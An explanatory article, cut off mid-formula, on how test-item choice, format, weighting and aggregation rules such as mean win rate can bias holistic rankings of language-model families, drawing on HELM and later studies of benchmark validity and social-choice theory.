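# Measurement bias in holistic language-model evaluation: how the choice of test questions can favour some model families

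## Holistic evaluation and how it ranks models

Holistic evaluation means testing a language model on many tasks, and often by several measures, to assess its abilities broadly. A language model is a program that takes in text (the prompt) and generates text in reply. The same model may summarise a news story, answer a medical question and write code, and its result on one task only roughly predicts its results on the others. So evaluators run many tests and combine the results, and most readers see only a single score for each model or a ranked list.

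The ranking depends on the models, but also on which questions the evaluators picked and how they combined the results. Measurement bias is a systematic difference in scores that does not reflect a difference in what the evaluators set out to measure. If this bias favours one developer's models over another's, they can rank higher even when neither developer's models are better.

An item is a single question or task, and a benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage of architecture, data and training, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Models in a family are trained on much the same material, so an item that suits one is likely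 to suit the others, and an unbalanced set of questions can raise or lower the whole family's scores. An aggregate score is one number calculated from results on many items or benchmarks. Its composition is the list of those items and their weights.

### From one answer to a place in the ranking

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) uses an anatomy question from MMLU as its running example. The question is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis (the correct answer).

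A harness (the software, prompts and tools evaluators use to test a model and read its answers) first turns the item into a prompt. Liang and colleagues put up to five solved questions of the same kind before the new one. They could then show all four options together and have the model choose one by producing a single token (a word or piece of a word), or they could put each option in a separate prompt and take the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The two methods can give very different scores. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense inference, Meta's OPT (175 billion parameters) scored 79.1% with separate prompts and no solved examples, but 30.2%, close to chance, with the options shown together after five solved examples.

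Suppose the model answers "homeostasis". The harness compares this with the answer key and records a 1; a wrong answer gets a 0. The average over all the anatomy items is the model's accuracy on anatomy, which is 0.571 in the worked example. Evaluators combine this with the model's accuracy on other subjects to get an MMLU score, then combine that with scores from other benchmarks in whatever aggregate they have chosen.

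Liang and colleagues ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. A model that came first on every benchmark would have a win rate of 1.0, while a model with a win rate of 0.5 would be as likely to win as to lose a comparison picked at random. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first on accuracy, winning more than 90% of its comparisons. Next came TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, and then Anthropic-LM v4-s3, an early Anthropic model with 52 billion.

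One answer about homeostasis has very little effect on a model's ranking. The team ran at most 1,000 items per dataset, and in a dataset of that size one answer changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. It changes the win rate only if it moves the model past a rival. With 30 models and 16 benchmarks, each model has up to 464 comparisons, so one more win adds about 0.2 percentage points. But in a near tie, where two models' aggregate scores differ by at most one percentage point, a few items can decide which model ranks higher.

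### The HELM project

Holistic evaluation takes its name from Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Liang and colleagues wanted to test broadly and state openly what was missing, use several metrics for each task, and evaluate every model under the same conditions. Equal conditions mattered in 2022 because earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the benchmarks in HELM's core set, and the papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic-LM v4-s3 had no dataset in common. The team raised the average to 96.0% for 30 models from 12 organisations, in 4,939 runs.

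The basic unit of the evaluation is the scenario, a task in a particular domain and language, represented by a dataset. The core set has 16 scenarios, all in English. Nine are question answering, two are ranking passages by relevance to a query, and two are summarisation. Sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection and miscellaneous text classification have one each. Another 26 scenarios cover narrower topics such as reasoning, copyright and disinformation.

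The team had to use its judgement to choose these scenarios, as any team would. It drew up candidate tasks from the tracks of a 2022 conference on computational linguistics, dropped those that did not suit English text models, and kept those it judged to be user-facing. It then picked datasets with coverage and its own resources in mind. If every scenario counts equally, question answering makes up more than half of the accuracy win rate, so a model family that answers questions well and summarises badly has an advantage over one with the opposite profile. The language of the tests matters too. YaLM, a model with 100 billion parameters from the Russian company Yandex, won fewer than 25% of its accuracy comparisons, and Liang and colleagues suspected that the large amount of Russian in its training was the reason. Its low rank may accurately reflect its ability in English and still be a poor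 guide to its general ability.

The HELM team measured up to seven metrics for each scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how well a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness is worst-case accuracy under changes such as typos, and fairness is worst-case accuracy under changes such as a switch of dialect. Bias in HELM refers to stereotypes and uneven representation in the text a model generates, not to measurement bias. Of the 112 possible pairs of core scenario and metric, the team measured 98.

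The result for each model is therefore a table, which Liang and colleagues chose not to reduce to a single number. They argued that in a broad enough evaluation, one model will almost always be better in some circumstances and another in others, so naming a winner means deciding, openly or not, how much each circumstance matters. For instance, an organisation that wants to run a model on phones should give more weight to efficiency. In their own results, models' rankings differed sharply between measures. T0++, a small model with 11 billion parameters, was the most toxic in head-to-head comparisons but among the three least biased by gender, while OpenAI's davinci was among the four most biased and one of the less toxic. The team did not believe that any one way of combining the results could satisfy all preferences or suit all circumstances. They still saw a use for single numbers, which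 they compared to GDP and calorie counts as reductive and flawed but useful in practice.

For accuracy, toxicity and most of the other metrics, they did publish win rates, which combine results from many scenarios into one ranking per metric. But they refused to combine those rankings into a single overall one.

### Who relies on rankings

Anyone choosing a model in 2026 can find a single score elsewhere. *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, the front page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, shows an Intelligence Index beside speed and cost to help readers pick a model and a provider. The company's narrower Decision Index v2.1, which covers tasks such as document decisions and tool calling, combines six weighted evaluations.

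Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, has no fixed set of test items. Its users write their own prompts, so the test consists of whatever they choose to ask. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, described how users compare two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. Arena's *$100M in eight months* puts the number of votes in the tens of millions. AI developers and other companies pay Arena for detailed analyses drawn from its users, a business that had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

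According to DeFi Rate, the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket will both settle their "best AI model" contracts by Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December 2026. Both use the version without style control, an adjustment for features such as length and formatting that can sway voters. If models tie for first place, the one with the higher Arena score wins. If their scores are also tied, Polymarket chooses the company whose name comes first alphabetically.

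Rankings also feed into larger comparisons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has sections that compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, and the United States with China. Such comparisons depend on the choice of benchmarks, and relatively few institutions make the influential ones. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) started from a registry of 248 benchmarks, of which 134 met their criteria. Three countries produced 83% of the output. Institutions' influence, estimated from citations and from stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, had a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one institution has everything. These figures are rough because the study used a language model to infer where each author worked. The concentration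 means that a few groups' ideas of what is worth asking spread very widely, though it is not in itself bias.

### Statistical terms

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). It is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. HELM's 30 models form 435 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 between two rankings without ties would mean that about 22 pairs were in opposite orders.

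Researchers have borrowed other tools from the testing of people. Item response theory (IRT) is a group of statistical models that estimate ability and item difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In a common version, the chance that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

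An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one group than for another group of equal estimated ability. For example, if a set of Llama models and a set of Qwen models had the same estimated ability, but 80% of the Llama models and 50% of the Qwen models got the homeostasis item right, the item would show DIF, provided chance could not explain the gap.

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. When it is strong, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the choice of benchmarks affects their ranking less, except perhaps among models with nearly equal scores.

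### Where a family advantage can enter

Bias can enter most obviously through the choice of questions. TNLG v2 and Anthropic-LM v4-s3 had very similar accuracy on most of HELM's scenarios, but TNLG v2 led by 38.5% to 28.7% on NaturalQuestions without reference texts and by 34.3% to 22.3% on WikiFact. Both benchmarks test recall of facts. Adding more benchmarks of this type would favour TNLG v2, and leaving them out might reverse the order of the two models. The effect of a choice is sometimes hard to predict. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with 62.0% against 36.2% for the runner-up, even though the questions were written to trip up its relative davinci.

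Weights have much the same effect as the choice of items, since a benchmark that counts double is as good as two.

Training exposure is harder for outsiders to see. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items or their answers, and Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much it had affected their results. A developer can also train a model for the kind of task in the test without using the test items. The source of the text may matter too, because some of the 30 models had been trained on The Pile, a large text collection that HELM also used for testing, and others had not.

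Scores can also depend on how much a model may reason before it answers. A single-token answer leaves no room to work anything out. Many current models write at length before answering, and their results can depend on the reasoning budget, the amount of text or computation they may use. The wording of the prompt matters too. In HELM, no one format was best for every model, so identical prompts did not test all families under equally favourable conditions.

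The way a benchmark scores guesses can also favour some model families over others. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a wrong answer and an abstention (declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know") both earn zero. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a family whose training encourages abstention is at a disadvantage against one that always guesses.

An answer key is enough to grade the homeostasis question, but a person or another language model has to grade an essay or a long piece of advice. That grader may favour a certain style or, if it is a model, answers from its own family.

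## When a difference between model families is bias

One model family may score higher than another because it is better at what the evaluators set out to measure, and a good test would show this. A gap in scores is therefore not in itself evidence of bias. Whether it is bias depends on what the score is supposed to mean, so the evaluators have to state that before anyone can decide.

Bias between model families is related to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" and "general capability" are also hard to observe directly. A test with poor validity is biased only if its errors affect some families more than others. For example, a reasoning test that depends too much on general knowledge measures reasoning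 less well, but it doesn't favour any family if they all have the same general knowledge.

### One index, two names

Take two imaginary families. Models in Family A get 80% of coding items right and 64% of all other items. Models in Family B get 70% of both. If coding makes up a share w of an index, A's lead in percentage points is

10w − 6(1 − w) = 16w − 6

which is zero when w is 0.375. Family A therefore comes first whenever coding makes up more than 37.5% of the index. At 60%, A scores 73.6 and B scores 70.

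Now suppose the makers of the 60% version call it an index of general capability. Every item may be well written and every score accurate, but a reader who concludes that A is better across the board has been misled, because B is better at everything except coding. The index is biased towards A unless general capability consists mostly of coding. Coding does take planning, logic and careful reading, and giving it a large share would make sense if coding scores predicted performance in many other kinds of work. The makers are free to value coding highly, but to call the index general they would need evidence that coding scores do predict this.

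If they call the same index "software engineering", the scores stay the same but A's first place becomes a correct finding. The index may even understate A's lead, which is 10 points on coding alone but 3.6 with the other items included. Unless those items test something that software engineers need, the index is now biased against A.

Evaluators should therefore name what a test measures before they see the results, because a developer that has already seen the scores can usually find some description under which its own models rank first.

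### A format that only some families have practised

If two model families know the same facts but only one has practised a knowledge test's multiple-choice format in training, that family will probably score higher. Reweighting the questions cannot fix this, because they all use the same format. Renaming the test helps only in the unusual case where someone wants a model to fill in multiple-choice forms. For any other purpose, the gap in scores is bias, though to an outsider it looks like a gap in knowledge.

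Some indirect evidence suggests that format has its own influence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was designed to measure, then checked which ones ranked the models alike. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with each other, although benchmarks for the same concept ought to agree better.

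One part of the study compared the effects of format and concept across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. For example, a multiple-choice benchmark of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with free answers.

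This only partly supports the worry about practised formats. The sharpest divide was between answers graded by a language model and all others, while multiple-choice items and free answers with an exact key did not separate cleanly. Desai and colleagues also compared different benchmarks rather than the same questions in two formats, and agreement between rankings does not show which families gained. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to give every family the same training in the format and test them again.

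### What designers say their benchmarks measure

If so much depends on the purpose of a score, benchmark designers ought to state it clearly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often they do. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 benchmark papers and coded each one using the same set of questions.

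Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of cases the designers described a composite of several abilities, so the score depends on how much each ability counts.

Benchmark developers often chose items for convenience. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions reused from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model that struggles with large numbers can still do well. If one family had that weakness and another did not, the test would hide the difference.

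About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required some answers in a structured format such as JSON. A model can fail these items by formatting a correct answer incorrectly.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. More importantly, it recorded what designers did and reported, but not whether any model family benefited. A paper that never discusses validity may still contain a good test, but without a clear statement of purpose, readers have no standard for judging whether a gap between families is bias or a real difference.

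Even when a benchmark's purpose is clearly stated, the benchmark may measure something else. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias that includes items such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that the passage does not give enough information. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or just because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other benchmarks of social bias. A family that reasons well could therefore look less prejudiced than it is. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of social bias when they release a commercial model.

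### Rating items by what they demand

Researchers can examine a benchmark's items one by one instead of relying on its name. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 scales for the demands that an item can make. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves, both of which make it harder without requiring more ability.

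Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues say that every level has a written description and three sample items. In the well-known puzzle they use as an example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

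OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people also rated a sample and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

Zhou and colleagues then applied two criteria. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if its items' ratings for that ability average at least 2 and have a standard deviation of at least 1, so that it contains both easier and harder items. It is specific if the average rating stays below 2 for every demand that it is not supposed to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. These three were among the failures:

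| Benchmark | What its designers set out to measure | What it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge, finding patient details, arithmetic | Attention and scanning |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |

The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and the one for sensitivity is arguably too strict. A test of only hard logic problems, all rated 4, would fail it because the ratings do not vary. Since the count of failures depends on these cut-offs, it is less secure than the finding that benchmarks mix demands.

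Questions that require several abilities at once can favour a family because families differ in their strengths. The team tested 15 models from three groups: OpenAI's models, Llama models, and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were stronger at logical and quantitative reasoning. A "reasoning" benchmark that also requires a lot of scientific knowledge will tend to favour large models over small ones that reason better.

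A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 90.5% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH (olympiad mathematics), 59.1% on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. The designers of all four benchmarks presented them as tests of reasoning. GPQA requires less reasoning than easy OlymMATH, but it also requires knowledge of natural and applied science, and the model scored slightly lower on it.

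The demand ratings also allow an estimate of ability that depends much less on the mix of items. For each scale, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve. As in item response theory, the model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. When Zhou and colleagues did this for natural science, Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the items right and had an estimated ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 item would bring its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its estimated ability.

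This removes much of the effect of composition from each separate ability. It does not produce an overall ranking, because combining 18 abilities into one number still requires weights. The ratings describe items, not models, so they cannot show that one family has practised a format and another has not. They also don't capture everything that makes an item hard. When Zhou and colleagues used them to predict which items a model would get right, the predictions ranked an item the model got right above one it got wrong about 84% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 75% on held-out benchmarks, where chance is 50%.

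### Uneven performance inside one benchmark

An average can also mislead when a model does well on one part of a benchmark and badly on another. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a measure of this called Harmony. They first sort a benchmark's items into k clusters, putting together items to which the model responds in similar ways. Let wᵢ be cluster i's share of the items, aᵢ the model's accuracy on it and μ its accuracy on the whole benchmark. Each cluster gets a value

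pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

scaled so that the values add up to 1. A cluster counts for less the further its accuracy is from the average, and b, which depends on how spread out the accuracies are, sets how quickly. Harmony is then the normalised entropy of these values:

H = −(1/log k) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

It equals 1 when the clusters are the same size and the model is equally accurate on all of them, and it approaches 0 when one cluster dominates.

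Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that Harmony can be low either because a benchmark's items are spread unevenly across clusters or because a model's scores differ between clusters. Suppose a biology benchmark has three clusters, with 80%, 10% and 10% of the items, and a model gets 70% right in each. Harmony is 0.58, although the average equals the model's score in every cluster. If the clusters are instead equal in size and the model scores 90%, 60% and 60%, the average is still 70% and Harmony is 0.63. The two values are almost the same even though their causes differ. A low value is therefore a reason to examine the average more closely, but it cannot distinguish a biased benchmark from a real difference in ability.

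The team calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and OLMo. Harmony varied a great deal between benchmarks. The researchers then removed items that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The comparison is not quite even, because they removed more items from benchmarks with low Harmony. A shift in accuracy changes a ranking only if it affects some models more than others.

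Larger Qwen and Llama models tended to perform less evenly than smaller ones, while larger Gemma and OLMo models performed more evenly. This suggests that the same average may summarise one family's abilities well and another's poorly.

### Why no mix is neutral

Anyone who builds a broad index can fairly answer complaints about its composition by saying that it must contain some mix of items and no mix is neutral. Weighting every benchmark equally favours the type of task with the most benchmarks, such as question answering in HELM. Weighting every subject equally makes the result depend on how the subjects are divided, since splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry would double the weight of mathematics relative to every other subject. Matching the mix to real use isn't neutral either, because programmers and teachers use models differently, and people use models most for what the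 models already do well.

Earlier research on evaluation offers some support. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024. On the narrower question of whether to test with typical or deliberately difficult items, they concluded that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

The reply is correct, but it does not make every mix equally good. A stated purpose rules out many mixes, even if it does not determine a single best one. An index of software engineering, for example, should not be 40% history questions. Measuring "general capability" is a broader purpose and rules out far fewer mixes. If reasonable evaluators would accept any coding share from 10% to 60%, Family A comes first in some acceptable indexes and Family B in others, so the scores do not establish that either is better in general.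 A family that led throughout that range would have a much stronger claim to being better.

The reply does not work for the knowledge test whose format only one family was trained on. The two families have the same factual knowledge, but no mix of those items would rank them as equal.

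## How weights and aggregation rules decide a ranking

Two evaluators who record identical scores on the same tests can still rank the models differently, because they may choose different weights or rules for combining the scores. These effects follow from arithmetic, so a few invented scores are enough to prove that the ranking can reverse.

### Weighted means

The most common rule is the mean, with or without explicit weights. If sᵢ(m) is model m's score on task i and wᵢ is the task's weight, the aggregate score is

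S(m) = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(m)

where the weights add up to 1. One model's lead over another is the sum of its leads on the separate tasks, each multiplied by the task's weight.

Suppose model A scores 80 in maths and 60 in coding, while model B scores 70 and 72. If maths has weight w, A's lead is

10w − 12(1 − w) = 22w − 12

so A comes first only if maths has more than 12/22 of the weight, or about 55%. With equal weights B wins by 71 to 70, and with 60% on maths A wins by 72 to 70.8. The two models are in a near tie for any maths weight from 50% to 59%.

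Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two models whenever each beats the other on at least one task, because an evaluator could put almost all the weight on a task that either model wins. If one model beats the other on every task, no choice of weights will reverse their order.

The spread of scores on each benchmark also acts as an unpublished weight. On a maths test where A led by 20 points instead of 10, the test would need to carry only 12/32 (37.5%) of the weight for A to draw level, so A would come first under equal weights. An index that weights all its benchmarks equally therefore gives the most influence to those on which models' scores differ most, and almost none to a benchmark on which every model scores between 90 and 92.

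### Mean win rate and the third model

Mean win rate avoids this problem by ignoring margins. With T tasks and M models, and bᵢ(m) for the number of other models that m beats on task i, the formula is

W(m) = (1/T) · Σ bᵢ(m) / (M − 1)

When models are ranked by win rate, a win by 20 points counts the same as a win by a tenth of a point. A model's result also depends on which other models are in the list.

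Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks. If they are the only two models, A has a win rate of 0.6 and B has 0.4. Now add C, a slightly weaker sibling of B that ranks just below B on every task:

| | Tasks 1–3 (order A, B, C) | Tasks 4–5 (order B, C, A) | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Adding C moves B into first place, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed. B gains a win over C on all five tasks, but A gains one only on the three tasks where it already beat B.

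The effect grows with the number of siblings. If A beats B on a share p of the tasks and B has k such siblings, A's win rate is p and B's is 1 − p/(k + 1), so B ranks first whenever p is below (k + 1)/(k + 2). With one sibling, B ranks first unless A beats it on at least two thirds of the tasks. With nine, the threshold is ten elevenths, or about 91%. If A's developer lists as many close siblings of A, the two effects cancel and A ranks first again. The rule therefore favours families that have more close relatives in the list than their rivals.

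In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed HELM's scores for 37 models. They found that the order of the top two, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model, depended on whether the list included the smaller Cohere Medium. They argued that such reversals are to be expected, because developers usually release a model in several sizes with similar training, and the largest tends to be better than the others at everything. A developer could even deliberately push a model to the top by submitting many slightly worse near-copies of it.

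Mean win rate also depends on how evaluators group datasets. HELM combined 40 datasets into 16 scenarios before it counted wins. If one model wins on two datasets and its rival wins on two others, they tie. Merging the first two datasets into one scenario gives the rival two wins out of three. Perlitz and colleagues found no sign that datasets in the same scenario ranked models more similarly than datasets in different scenarios, so the grouping had little justification. Counting every dataset separately also reduced, from 22% to 14%, the estimated chance that the top two models would swap places under resampling.

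Missing results can affect a ranking just as much. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios averages 0.6 and ranks below a model with 0.8 on all three. If nobody reports the first model's third result and the average covers only the other two, that model scores 0.9 and ranks first.

### Tasks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares combining task results into a ranking to counting votes, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Mean win rate then matches the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Without ties, the two produce the same ranking. Giving a task more weight is like giving a voter extra votes.

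Giving some metrics more votes than others can change which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) applied nine voting rules to HELM's results as of April 2023, treating metrics such as accuracy, toxicity and efficiency as voters. When every metric had one vote, text-davinci-002 beat or tied with each of the other 36 models head to head. When the researchers gave toxicity five votes, and bias and fairness three each, seven of the nine rules ranked Yandex's YaLM first, despite its low win rate for accuracy in 2022.

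The choice of voters also affected the result. When Lanctot and colleagues treated 39 HELM scenarios, rather than the metrics, as the voters, another OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, beat every other model in head-to-head comparisons.

Pairwise majority is one way to stop a third model from affecting the order of two others. It places A above B if A beats B on more tasks than it loses to B. In the sibling example, A stays ahead of B by three tasks to two, however many siblings B has. But pairwise majority sometimes produces no ranking, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

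Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM's results on the formal logic questions in MMLU. Their voters are three metrics:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Answer length (shorter is better) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so the comparisons form a cycle. A search over sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics found such cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

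Averaging each model's rank across the metrics removes the cycles but brings back the third-model problem. Gordienko and colleagues added a Llama 2 model to the high-school world history ranking, where it was less accurate than all 15 models already listed. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The new model was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's rank on response time. The team found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

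### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this sort. Zhang and Hardt restated the theorem for benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task. No such benchmark can always produce a consistent ranking and also meet these four conditions:

- **Universality:** the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.
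- **Pareto efficiency:** if every task places one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task always decides the order.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the final order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

The proof relies on a cycle like the one in the formal logic results. A group of tasks is decisive if, whenever they all agree on the order of two models, the final ranking has the same order. By Pareto efficiency, all the tasks together are decisive. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts, where the tasks in the first part rank three models X, Y, Z, those in the second rank them Z, X, Y, and all other tasks rank them Y, Z, X. Both parts place X above Y, so the final ranking must as well. Z must then come either below X, an order found only in the first part, or above Y, an order found only in the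 second. In either case, the final ranking agrees with one part on a pair that every other task orders the opposite way, and the independence condition can be used to show that this part is decisive. Repeating the argument shrinks the group to a single task, which is a dictator.

Each of the usual rules therefore has a drawback. Mean win rate violates independence, and pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking. The theorem does not cover the weighted mean, because it uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Under fixed weights, adding a model cannot change the order of two others. But the evaluator has to decide how many points in coding equal a point in maths, and may have no good basis for deciding.

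The theorem proves that some combination of task rankings will cause problems for any rule based on order alone, but finding out how often such combinations occur requires real score tables. Real tasks and metrics do not rank models in every conceivable way, and some patterns are harmless. For example, suppose the models can be placed along a line from small and fast to large and accurate, and each metric has one best point on that line, with models ranking lower the further they are from it. These rankings are called single-peaked, and pairwise majority orders the models without cycles when they occur. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from HELM's MMLU results. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects.

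### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

A holistic evaluation is supposed to contain varied tasks, but the more varied the tasks are, the more the ranking can change when the weights change or models are added. Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off on existing benchmarks. Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models in the same order and close to 1 when the rankings look random.

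To test the stability of seven benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones, in different proportions for different tasks. If a share α of a task's answers stays intact, the expected gap between any two models on that task shrinks to α times its former size, just as if the task's weight had been multiplied by α. The researchers were in effect searching for the weights that would disturb the ranking most.

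The more diverse benchmarks were much less stable. Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that changed order. GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the search reversed 11% of pairs. Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, had a diversity of 0.82. The search reversed 54% of its pairs, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.08.

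These figures come from extreme weights, since the search could make one task count a hundred times as much as another. A limit of twice as much is more informative, because reasonable evaluators could easily disagree by that amount. Under that limit, the search still reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one of the 100 models about 45 places. But this is still the worst case the search found, and a typical choice of weights would change less. The researchers also used only the top 100 models, many of which probably had similar scores.

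Zhang and Hardt tested how adding models affects rankings by mean win rate on 11 other benchmarks. They ranked the top fifth of each leaderboard alone, then searched for the set of lower-ranked models whose addition would change that order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved at least half of the possible distance. For seven of the 11, half the distance was only two places, because those benchmarks came from an evaluation of image generators that covered 26 models, and the top fifth had about five. The correlation between diversity and instability was also weaker here, at 0.61, and the researchers had to estimate missing scores.

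Perlitz and colleagues sampled scenarios at random instead of looking for the worst case. They repeatedly drew 16 scenarios from HELM's own 16, allowing repeats, and ranked the models on each draw. The rankings varied enough for them to conclude that a different, equally valid choice of scenarios could well have produced another winner. When they drew new questions within the same scenarios instead, the full ranking stayed fairly stable, although the top two models still often changed places. Their method assumes that HELM's scenarios are like a random sample of those its designers might have chosen.

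### The cost of training to the top

Mean win rate has an advantage if a developer trains a model on the test itself. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it first. They assumed that the model would get a perfect score on those tasks and that all other scores would stay the same.

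Under the arithmetic mean, the best strategy is simple. The developer sorts the tasks by how far the model is from a perfect score, then trains on them in that order until the total gain covers its deficit. If Gᵢ is the i-th largest possible gain, Δ is the gap between the model's mean and the leader's, and there are m tasks, the number needed is the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m · Δ

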